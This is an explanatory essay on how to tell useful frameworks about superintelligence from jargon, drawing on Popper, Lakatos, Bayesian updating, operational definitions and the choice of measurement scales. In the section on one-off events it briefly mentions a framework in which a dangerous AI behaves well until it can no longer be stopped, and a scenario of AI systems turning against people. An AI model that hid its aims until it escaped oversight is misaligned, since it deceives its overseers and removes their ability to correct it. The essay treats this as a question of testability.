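# Telling useful frameworks from jargon in speculation about superintelligence

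## Why frameworks about superintelligence are hard to judge

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. Current systems outdo experts at some tasks and do poorly at others that people find routine, so whether a system counts as superintelligent depends heavily on how "nearly all" is interpreted. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether superintelligence will come, how quickly, and with what results, and much of their argument uses terms from a handful of frameworks.

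A framework is a set of concepts and assumptions that people use to describe and predict how advanced AI will develop. Some frameworks have led to measurements, bets and public corrections, while others mainly supply vocabulary. Some of that vocabulary is jargon, meaning special terms that plain words could replace without losing meaning, or that leave a reader unsure what the writer is claiming.

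### The shared terms

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. "Fast" and "slow" describe its speed or shape, and writers measure these in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts clock time, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano looks at how quickly the economy grows. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that the two measures can diverge if AI improves rapidly inside laboratories before anyone outside uses it. (Theirs is a review for the policy research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it.)

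Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, whether or not progress accelerates as a result. Many writers reserve the term for a stronger version, such as the one Fortune (2026) describes in its report on a post from the AI company Anthropic, in which AI systems autonomously design, build and train their own successors. The weaker loop is already running, since AI systems write code and produce training data for the next generation, but the stronger one has not begun. The stronger version also has no obvious starting date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) grants that it is not a single moment, though he finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun.

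An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating AI progress caused by AI improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, roughly defines it as years of progress compressed into months or less. AI can improve AI without causing an explosion. If AI systems took over more and more of the research while the remaining problems grew harder at the same rate, progress would continue at its old pace.

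"Singularity" is the loosest of these terms. It usually means a point beyond which technology changes so rapidly or deeply that present ways of predicting the future stop working, but some writers use it to mean runaway self-improvement.

### Why the usual checks fail

People usually judge a forecasting method by comparing its past forecasts with what happened, but almost no forecasts about superintelligence can be checked this way yet. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks resolved forecasts even for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most people expect to arrive before superintelligence. AGI means AI with roughly human ability across a wide range of work. A good record on other questions may not help much either. In one tournament that Sarma and colleagues describe, expert forecasters and specialists spent months in structured discussion of AI risks and still disagreed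 substantially.

These frameworks are also hard to judge because their main claims concern a single event. A doctor who gives patients a 70% chance of recovery can check that figure by counting how many of several hundred patients recovered. A takeoff will happen only once, if at all. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of a takeoff by some date at 70% and another puts it at 10%. If the takeoff happens by then, the first forecaster gave the actual outcome seven times the probability that the second did. If it doesn't, the second did better by three to one (90% against 30%). Either result should shift opinion toward the forecaster who did better, but neither would establish that 70% or 10% was the right number, or that the forecaster's reasoning was sound.

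In most sciences the remedy would be to wait for better evidence, but many people who take superintelligence seriously think they can't wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and with it many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, quotes the GovAI paper's warning that once such an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". Sarma and colleagues also expect that clarity may come too late to act on.

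This is a reason to examine the frameworks early, by whatever means are available. It isn't evidence that any of them is correct, because the same reasoning would apply to any imagined catastrophe that gave no warning. The GovAI paper does not present the explosion as certain. According to Olson, it lists several things that could prevent it: shortages of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns, and long training runs.

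People who accept the same early evidence interpret it differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025 on the automation of AI research. It reports that some observers see AI's growing role in that research as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration are coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. GovAI cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. "Mundane" is now hard to defend as a description of how the work gets done, but the increase doesn't show that progress will accelerate. Sarma and colleagues observe that more automation may be needed just to maintain the present rate of progress.

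### Three jobs of a special term

Because there is so little to check a framework against, judging it depends largely on whether its terms at least mean something definite. Writers use special terms for three different purposes, and the same word can serve all three.

A term can compress a claim that the reader already understands. "Intelligence explosion", for example, can stand for an argument that GovAI spells out in steps. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research. A company can copy an AI system and run the copies in parallel, so once AI can do this research, the company could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. Those researchers would build better AI systems, which would enlarge the effective workforce again. Someone who knows these steps loses nothing when a writer replaces them with two words. A critic can still examine the steps and ask, for instance,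 what millions of extra researchers would accomplish if they all had to wait for the same computers.

Specialist terms can also mark a distinction that ordinary words blur. "Superintelligence is coming fast" might mean that it will arrive soon, or that AI will improve quickly from human ability to superintelligence. Specialists say "timelines" for the time until arrival and "takeoff" for the improvement beyond human ability. Short timelines and a fast takeoff don't have to go together. Sarma and colleagues note that *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its early dates, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff, and one could equally expect a sudden takeoff fifty years from now.

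"My timelines are short" means little until the speaker names the endpoint. Mowshowitz lists six endpoints that people use, among them the first system with some particular ability, the point at which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone. Even milestones that sound alike can have very different forecast dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor."

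The remaining use is to give the appearance of a claim. The listener feels they have learned something but could not say what would make it false. "The singularity has begun" runs this risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said something very close to it at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October 2026. In his introduction to the published speech (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*), he also gives reasons in plain words, saying that AI has begun to operate at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously, and that economists and policymakers should expect significant, rapid change. People can check whether AI is making discoveries without human direction, but it is less clear how they would check whether those discoveries amount to a singularity.

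The essayist Freddie deBoer turns this into a general objection. In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, he says there are no fixed criteria for when a singularity is occurring, so nobody can ever declare a prediction about it wrong. AI has since surpassed his low estimate of its abilities, but his objection doesn't depend on that estimate. The objection does go too far when applied to every use of the word "singularity". Each use has to be judged separately, because a writer who says which observations would count for and against a singularity has made a claim, even if other writers use the word loosely.

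Take a very short example: "The takeoff will be fast." In plain words, a person who says this usually means something like the following:

- AI will reach roughly human ability in intellectual work and then go far beyond it.
- It will cover that distance in months or less.
- Governments and the public will have too little time to respond.

These are separate claims, and a reasonable person can accept one and reject another. Sarma and colleagues describe a view on which AI eventually far surpasses people, but only a decade or more after it has fully automated AI research, because hardware, data or missing theoretical insights hold it back. Somebody else might agree that takeoff will take months and still expect governments to be ready, because weaker AI will have transformed the economy and given them ample warning. A takeoff could also last years and catch everyone by surprise, if companies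 keep their best systems to themselves. Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the others. A steeply rising graph of AI performance is relevant to the speed of takeoff, but judging how governments will respond takes other evidence, such as a study of how legislatures handle emergencies. A reader who accepts the five-word sentence as a whole may have thought about only one of its claims.

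### Why the vocabulary matters now

These terms were once for specialists and enthusiasts, but they now appear in documents that people act on. Anthropic's safety policy names autonomous AI research and development as a threshold for stronger precautions. The White House's National Security Memorandum on AI and the EU's AI Act both highlight AI that builds AI as a concern, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

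Investors also encounter these ideas. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese business report on the filing, listed recursive self-improvement among the risks the company disclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it as the company's core business plan. Both readings can be right, but an investor would need to know whether the term refers to engineers directing AI systems that write code or to AI systems running the research themselves. Part of the filing uses ordinary language that an auditor could check without first defining special terms. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research.

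### True frameworks and productive frameworks

A framework is true if its central claims match what happens, and productive if it leads people to predictions, measurements or corrections they would not otherwise have made. A framework is often both, but it can be one without the other.

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on the efficiency of heat engines while wrongly treating heat as a fluid that an engine neither creates nor destroys. The limit still holds, and engineers still use it. By contrast, it is almost certainly true that AI will transform society at a pace that depends on technical progress and on how institutions respond, but nobody could lose a bet on that claim, design a measurement around it, or change a plan because of it.

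A framework can also be useful in a more modest way, by helping people plan. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts of AGI as scenarios, much as military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A scenario can improve an emergency plan even if its events never occur, but it can do this without anyone learning anything new about AI. Preparing for the wrong scenario also uses up money and attention. So if a framework helps planners, that is weak evidence that it is productive and even weaker evidence that it is true.

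People can also judge whether a framework about superintelligence has been productive before they can tell whether it is true. Nobody yet knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but people can already check, from a record going back decades, whether the idea has led anyone to measure something, risk a prediction or admit a mistake. That record, whether good or poor, doesn't settle whether the explosion will happen.

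## Judging a framework by its predictions

The best-known rule for judging theories by their predictions comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. As a student in Vienna after the First World War, he wondered why Einstein's theory of gravitation seemed so unlike the theories of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler. Followers of the other three found confirmation everywhere they looked. Popper came to see this as a weakness, as he explains in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962).

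Karl Popper imagines two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority, so it could explain the first man by a need to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second by a need to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Because the theory fitted both men equally well, nobody could have used it to predict what either would do.

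Einstein's theory implied that the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight, so stars close to the Sun in the sky should look slightly out of place. Astronomers could photograph such stars only during an eclipse. They did so in 1919 and found the shift. If they had found none, the theory would have been in serious trouble. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, and that the more a theory forbids, the better it is. He called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would conflict with it.

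### What a framework rules out

The prediction "Progress in AI will accelerate" rules out almost nothing, because a supporter can say after any number of slow years that the acceleration is still to come. "By the end of 2028, AI systems will do nine-tenths of the research at a leading AI company without human direction" is riskier, because anyone with access to the company's records could find in January 2029 that it was false. Popper wanted people to agree in advance on which observations would refute a theory. Once the result is in, it is too easy to decide that the theory allowed for it.

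Karl Popper objected that followers of Freud and Adler claimed support from evidence that could not have counted against their theories. He did not think unfalsifiable ideas were meaningless or necessarily false. He expected some of what Freud and Adler had noticed to find a place in a later, testable psychology, and he thought nearly all scientific theories had grown out of myths.

Popper also noticed that a prediction can influence the event it describes. He named this the "Oedipus effect", after the oracle whose prophecy led Oedipus to kill his father. A forecast of rapid AI progress may attract the investment that brings it about, and a forecast of disaster may prompt precautions that prevent it. Forecasters can partly guard against this by making their forecasts conditional, such as by saying what they expect if governments do not intervene.

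Popper meant falsifiability to mark the boundary between science and everything else. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983) that no such boundary exists. He said falsifiability would make the claim that the Earth is flat scientific, because that claim is testable, even though it is false. He found no other feature that all sciences share and all other pursuits lack, and he recommended asking how well the evidence supports each claim. This is a good objection to the boundary, but we can judge a framework about superintelligence without one, because evidence can't support a claim that rules nothing out, whether or not anyone calls it scientific.

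Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist known for warning that superintelligence could destroy humanity, offers a similar rule as everyday advice. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, he recommends asking what a belief leads you to expect and, better still, what it tells you will not happen. Two people may argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there to hear it. If both expect a recorder left in the forest to pick up the crash, they disagree only about the word "sound". He also invents a professor who calls a novelist "retropositional" because his books show "alienated resublimation", and who can explain each term only by using the other. A student could pass an exam on the subject without learning anything about the novels.

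The rule allows claims about things that nobody has seen. Nobody sees the strength of gravity, but someone who knows it and the height of a building can predict when a ball dropped from the roof will hit the ground. A claim about superintelligence can pass in the same way if it implies something that people will be able to observe.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is less convincing. He says that phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things give off, never let anyone predict anything in advance. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how chemists found that some substances gain weight when they burn, and how defenders of the theory replied that phlogiston must have negative weight. They would not have needed that reply if the theory had ruled nothing out. The problem was how its defenders responded when it failed,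 which nobody could have found by examining the original theory.

### What to make of a failed prediction

Refuting a theory is harder than Popper's eclipse example suggests. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a theory yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to knowledge in general. If a prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but we can't tell which from logic alone.

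*The discovery of Neptune and falsifiability* (Mayer, 2012) applies this to a case from the 1840s. Newton's laws, together with the known planets, implied an orbit for Uranus that it did not follow. Either the laws were wrong, the list of planets was incomplete, or both. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France kept the laws and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. In 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune close to the position Le Verrier had given him. Mayer argues that proposing a new planet was more than an excuse, because other people could check separately whether it existed. Galle's search could have found only stars.

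When a forecast fails, supporters of a framework about AI can likewise blame a shortage of chips, a badly designed test, or companies that keep their best systems secret. Any of these might be the real reason, so it would be too strict to require people to abandon a framework after its first failure.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of theories instead, which he called a research programme. Its hard core consists of the claims that its supporters will not give up. When predictions fail, they adjust other assumptions, which form a protective belt around the core. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) gives Newton's three laws of motion and law of gravitation as an example of a hard core. Assumptions about the number of planets or how the atmosphere bends light belong to the belt.

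Lakatos thought it normal for scientists to protect a programme's hard core by adjusting its other assumptions, and he judged those adjustments by the predictions they produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he called a programme progressive if each new version predicts something that earlier versions and rival programmes did not, and some of those predictions turn out to be true. He called a programme degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing.

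Lakatos's favourite example of a successful prediction was the return of a comet, which Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to forecast for about 1758. Halley gave only an approximate date, though Lakatos told his listeners that he had calculated it to the minute. French astronomers who later allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn still missed the comet's closest approach to the Sun by about a month. The prediction was impressive even so, because rival theories of the 1680s held that comets were divine warnings or bodies that travelled in straight lines and never came back.

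Lakatos's example of degeneration is Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. When it happened in Russia, Marxists found an explanation, and they found others when socialist countries had revolts and quarrelled with one another. Each explanation might have been correct, but according to Lakatos, Marxists devised all of them after the event, and none led to any new discovery.

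In a framework about an intelligence explosion, the hard core, the claim its supporters won't give up, might be that AI able to do AI research will greatly speed up AI progress. The expected date belongs to the protective belt of assumptions they can revise. If the date passes and supporters only move it back by five years, they have protected the hard core and learned nothing. They do better if they say that a shortage of computing power caused the delay, and predict that laboratories with more computing power will soon pull ahead by a stated amount. Others can then test that prediction, as astronomers tested the prediction of Neptune by looking for it.

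Lakatos set no limit on how many times a framework's supporters may postpone a predicted date. His friend Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher of science, thought this ruined the method. He argued that requiring scientists to abandon degenerating programmes would end some that would have recovered, but that without this requirement the method forbids nothing and "anything goes". Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists. People could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they kept its failures on the public record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos's surviving letters contain no developed reply to Feyerabend, and the problem is still open.

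Degenerating frameworks sometimes recover. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that environmental explanations of IQ differences between groups were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn showed that average scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next in many countries, far too quickly for heredity to explain. A verdict of "degenerating" therefore describes a framework's record so far and doesn't show that its hard core is false. Funders and legislators can still use such a verdict, as a lender uses a credit history.

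### Predictions made before and after the fact

Lakatos gave theories little credit for explaining facts that their authors already knew. Philosophers call fitting a theory to known facts "accommodation". The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell thought that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impressed only the ignorant. Logic supports Mill, since a theory's claims are the same whether its author wrote it before or after the observation.

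A thought experiment in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) shows why the timing of a prediction can matter. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down the same hundred results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Most people would trust only the second person about the hundredth toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in 2⁹⁹, so this person almost certainly has a reliable method, even if nobody else knows what it is.

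Timing also helps to reveal a common fault called overfitting. Suppose a forecaster has twelve yearly measurements of AI performance. A curve with twelve adjustable numbers can pass through every point and still miss the thirteenth badly, because it has followed the measurement errors as well as the trend. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike derived a correction for this in 1973. Roughly, the expected accuracy of a model on new data is

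log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − number of adjustable parameters

Adding a parameter is worthwhile only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. Someone who has both the data and the model can apply this test without knowing which came first. But outsiders often can't see how many curves a forecaster tried and discarded. When they can't, a prediction made in advance is much better evidence than a good fit to existing data.

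Accommodation can sometimes support a claim. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of averaging a class's test scores. The claim about the average comes entirely from the data, and the data support it as strongly as possible. Old facts can also count in favour of a new theory. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain, and Einstein's theory gave the right figure without being adjusted to fit it. Elie Zahar persuaded his colleague Lakatos to count such cases as novel predictions too. On this amended view, a prediction is novel if nobody used the predicted fact to build the framework and rival frameworks do not make the same prediction.

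Many people now say that their framework predicted the rise of large language models. Books and blog posts are dated, so readers can check what those people wrote beforehand. The number of other predictions they made also matters, because a writer who makes fifty predictions will probably get a few surprising ones right.

### Comparing a framework with its rival

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing probabilities in the light of evidence, gives a way to measure how much a prediction is worth:

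odds after = odds before × P(evidence | framework) / P(evidence | rival)

The odds are how probable the framework is relative to its rival. P(evidence | framework) is the probability of the evidence if the framework is true. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the only part of the formula that depends on the new evidence. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds, however well it fits the framework.

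Suppose three frameworks are used to predict whether a company's rate of progress, on a measure agreed in advance, will at least double within two years of AI taking over nearly all its research. Supporters of framework A expect the extra research to compound, so they give this outcome 80%. Supporters of framework B expect a shortage of computers to hold progress back, so they give it 20%. According to framework C, the effects of automation will be profound and complex. Its supporters can explain either outcome, and since nothing in the framework favours one over the other, it should be assigned 50% for each. Someone who starts with equal confidence in all three frameworks would update as follows after seeing the outcome:

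| Framework | Probability of doubling | Confidence before | After a doubling | After no doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 33% | 53% | 13% |
| B | 20% | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| C | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Neither outcome changes C's credibility. The probabilities of the two outcomes must add up to 100%, so C's supporters can't claim to have expected both with near certainty. They may still feel that C has gained support, because each outcome seemed to fit perfectly once they had seen it. Adler's followers made the same mistake with the two men and the child.

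Several questions can separate frameworks much better than one. If ten similar questions arise and the outcome A favours occurs in eight of them, the evidence favours A over B by 4,096 to 1 (4⁸ ÷ 4²) and over C by about 7 to 1. This calculation assumes the questions are independent, which is seldom true of AI benchmarks, since a single new model may raise many scores at once.

How well a framework's predictions seem to do also depends on which rival it is compared with. Popper admits in a footnote that his account of the eclipse was a little too simple, because classical physics can yield about half of Einstein's shift if light consists of particles. On that assumption both theories predicted a shift, so the astronomers had to measure whether it was nearer to 1.75 arcseconds, Einstein's figure, or to half that. Supporters of a framework about AI can make it look good by comparing it with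 the view that AI will never amount to much. Predicting better than that view is no longer much of an achievement, because almost every other view has done so.

The formula is hard to apply in practice because few frameworks about superintelligence come with numbers. Supporters have to supply their own, and two supporters of the same framework may honestly choose 80% and 40%. If the outcome doesn't occur, the second can say that this counts only against the first one's estimate. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, a survey of work on prediction, treat the inference from theory to framework as separate from the inference from phenomena to theory. A successful forecast by one supporter is evidence for that person's version, and it supports the framework only to the extent that other supporters would have made the same forecast.

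### Events that happen only once

Theories about unique events can be tested by their predictions, though some people object that this can't work for superintelligence because it will arrive once or not at all. The asteroid impact that most scientists blame for the end of the dinosaurs happened once. Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed it in 1980, based on the metal iridium in thin layers of clay. Their theory implied that the layer should be found around the world and that there should have been a huge crater of the same age. Geologists later identified both.

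A future event has left no traces, unlike a past one, but it may follow a series of earlier steps, and a framework can be tested at each of them. For automating AI research to cause an intelligence explosion, AI must first take over a growing share of the research. This must then speed up the research, rather than leave it waiting for computers or experiments, and the improved systems must speed it up again.

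A step is a useful test of a framework only if rival frameworks predict something different. AI is doing a growing share of the research at Anthropic, as the first step requires. But people who expect automation only to maintain the current rate of progress would also have expected this, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The disagreement is about the second step. Finding steps on which two sides differ takes effort, which is one reason Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano ended up betting on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

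A framework's early predictions may come true without giving much support to its later ones. Philosophers call a claim an arbitrary conjunction if evidence for one part doesn't support the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sentence that combines the composition of the Sun, the day of the week on a certain date, and the fact that 17 is prime. Predictions about superintelligence can have the same fault less obviously. Suppose someone predicts that AI will automate research, that progress will then explode, and that the resulting systems will turn against people. Correct forecasts about automation support the last claim only if both rest on the same assumptions.

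The objection is strongest against a framework that implies everything will look normal until the end, for example because a dangerous AI would behave well until it could no longer be stopped. Critics make this kind of objection to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Such a framework could be true, but years of good behaviour by AIs would not count for or against it, so its supporters would need other evidence.

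### Whether an untested idea deserves work

It can be reasonable to work on an idea without believing it. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan distinguished the context of acceptance, in which scientists decide what to believe, from the context of pursuit, in which they decide what to work on. He thought scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most important problems, but could reasonably pursue a newer one that was solving problems faster, even if it was still far behind.

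In *Speculation* (2018), the philosopher Peter Achinstein says that people speculate when they introduce assumptions without knowing of evidence for them, and he argues that the standards for judging speculations depend on the speculator's purposes. He discusses the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who in 1860 worked out how a gas would behave if it consisted of tiny colliding particles, without knowing that it did. Maxwell's calculations implied, to his surprise, that a gas should resist motion equally whether it was thin or dense. A few years later he confirmed this over a wide range of pressures in experiments at home.

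In *Science & Speculation* (2021), Adrian Currie says he thinks lack of evidence is a poor guide to whether a speculation is useful, and that people should consider what it does in an investigation, such as opening up new lines of research. By this standard, a framework about superintelligence that leads to new research could be useful even with very little evidence for it.

It is also reasonable to be patient with a framework. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should seem to shift as the Earth moves around the Sun, and astronomers did not detect this until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published it. Lakatos therefore advised treating young programmes leniently. But leniency is a reason to let people continue their work, not a reason to believe them. Astronomers accepted that the Earth moves long before 1838 because they had plenty of other grounds for it. A framework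 that has produced neither measurements nor successful predictions after decades of attention also has a weaker case for funding than it had at the start.

### Four questions to ask about a framework's predictions

1. What would its supporters be surprised to see, and by what date? If they can't name anything, the framework has made no prediction yet.
2. Did they state the prediction before the result was known, or at least without using the result to build the framework? If not, how many adjustable parts did they need to make it fit?
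3. How probable was the same result according to the best rival framework? If the rival's supporters expected it just as strongly, neither side gains.
4. When a prediction failed, what did the supporters change, and did the change lead to a new prediction that somebody could check?

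## Judging a framework by its terms and measures

People can check a prediction only if they agree on what its words and numbers refer to. Two forecasters who disagree about whether AGI will arrive by 2030 may both claim in 2031 to have been right, because they meant different things by "AGI". Similarly, the same progress can look steady or explosive depending on which unit the person drawing the graph chooses.

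### Defining a term by how to measure it

An operational definition specifies what to measure and how, so that two people who follow it reach the same verdict. The idea comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who squeezed materials at nearly a hundred times the pressure anyone had reached before. Existing gauges broke down at such pressures, so he had to devise new ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts, he declared in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it.

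His main example was length. People measure the distance to a goalpost with a tape, and the distance to the Moon by timing a round trip of light. Neither method works for a distant star, so astronomers rely on a longer chain of reasoning. Bridgman held that these were, strictly, different concepts with one name. He let scientists keep the single name if the methods gave the same numbers wherever both worked, but he warned that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff". Psychologists designed intelligence tests to compare people with one another, so calling an AI "a thousand times smarter than Einstein" uses the word far outside the range anyone has measured.

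Taken literally, Bridgman's rule prevents anyone from asking whether a test is a good one. If "intelligence" means the score on a certain quiz, then that quiz measures intelligence perfectly. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that the rule would give science a separate concept of length or temperature for each instrument, when science aims to connect such concepts. Physicists also use concepts that they can't measure directly, such as the stress inside a solid beam, because theory links them to things they can measure. Bridgman later admitted that he had gone too far. Psychologists kept a milder version, in which an operational definition states what evidence researchers will accept for the time being.

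### Whether a measure deserves its name

Once a concept means more than its measurement, people can ask how well the measurement captures it. Psychologists call this construct validity. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who set out the idea in 1955, proposed testing a measure against everything else that theory says about the concept. An anxiety questionnaire, for instance, should give higher scores to people waiting for surgery than to people on holiday, and the scores should fall after a calming treatment. If they don't, something is wrong with the questionnaire or with the theory of anxiety.

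Without such a theory, matching numbers do little to show that two instruments measure the same thing. *Operationism again*, a commentary on Bridgman, points out that a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape around their waist may both read 37.

AI researchers often name a test after the ability they hope it measures. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, gives the examples of a "reading comprehension" dataset and a "general language understanding" evaluation. Machines outscored people on both, and one headline announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But machines could do well on many such tests by using statistical patterns that happened to go with the right answers. AI systems now read far better than they did in 2021, but that doesn't vindicate the headline, because the earlier scores would have been the same even if the systems had never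 improved.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. They cite a 1964 report by two psychologists who trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The birds succeeded even with pictures they had never seen, but few would conclude that a pigeon's grasp of "person" resembles ours. They also describe an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but the models were confident in cases where people held back for lack of evidence. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that we need richer tests, since the researchers found this difference by examining behaviour more closely.

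### Replacing a vague term with a sharper one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. For example, people once counted whales as fish because whales live in the sea. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that left whales out, and they could then say much more that was true of all fish. Carnap wanted the new concept to be reasonably close to the old one, exact in its rules of use, fruitful (able to support many general statements), and as simple as those aims allow. People judge such a replacement by how well it serves its purpose, since it is neither true nor false.

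Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, asks what a concept of AGI would have to do and which candidates can do it. The answer may depend on the user. A court needs a threshold that both parties can recognise, while a scientist may prefer a profile of abilities with no threshold.

Explication also carries a risk. The sharper concept usually keeps the old name, and readers may go on hearing everything the old name suggested.

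### Taking the word away

You can test how much a name contributes by replacing it with a meaningless one. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, recommended this to his fellow AI researchers, who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He called these names wishful mnemonics. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott suggested that the researcher call it "G0034" instead and see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

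The computer runs the renamed program as before, so the reader supplied any meaning that seems lost. In *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky discusses another of McDermott's examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind. If both terms were replaced with arbitrary codes, nobody could tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers.

McDermott's test doesn't show that the original name was wrong. If G0034 can answer unfamiliar questions about unfamiliar stories as well as a person can, the researcher has a good case for calling it "UNDERSTAND" again, but he can't use the name as evidence for that case.

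*Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applies a similar test to arguments, borrowed from a party game in which players must describe a word without saying it. Yudkowsky guesses that if a group of futurists were asked whether artificial intelligence will exist in thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate one another on agreeing. If they then had to say what they expect to see without using that term or words like "computers" and "think", he guesses they might disagree about nearly everything. He thinks removing a troublesome word works better than defining it, because people can discuss a definition at length without ever saying what they expect to happen.

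This test is easy to misuse in a debate. People recognised water and talked sensibly about it for thousands of years before anyone could describe it as hydrogen and oxygen. If a writer can't yet restate "superintelligence" in other words, the idea may still be meaningful, but readers have reason to ask for examples and borderline cases.

### Choosing a scale

Even when everyone agrees on which systems are better than which, they may disagree about how much better. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains this with chess, where researchers usually report a program's strength as an Elo rating. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Suppose that a program starts level with an opponent whose strength never changes, and gains 40 points a year. Ignoring draws, its progress looks like this:

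| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's Elo rating rises linearly. Its odds of winning grow exponentially, by about 26% a year, but its chance of winning barely changes after the second decade. All three columns describe the same games, so "chess programs are improving exponentially" and "chess programs are improving linearly" can both be correct.

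The choice of scale can even produce an infinity. Suppose a system does one task an hour and starts by getting 90% of them right, and its accuracy rises by one percentage point a month. It makes a mistake every 10 hours on average at first, every 20 hours after five months, every 100 hours after nine months, and never after ten months. A graph of the time between mistakes rises to infinity, while a graph of accuracy is a straight line that stops at 100%.

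Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes only from how people measure something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained one at the hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it wasn't real. Ord notes that the time horizon, a popular measure of how long a task an AI can complete, behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes.

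The time between mistakes can still be a good measure. Someone who wants to leave a system unattended for a week cares a great deal about whether it fails every 100 hours or every 1,000, even though its accuracy differs by less than one percentage point. That purpose is an argument for using the scale. One could also argue for a measure because it tracks the hours of skilled labour a system saves, or because it follows a simple law that keeps predicting new results. A claim of "acceleration" that disappears on another reasonable scale needs an argument of this kind, because the acceleration may otherwise come only from the choice of scale.

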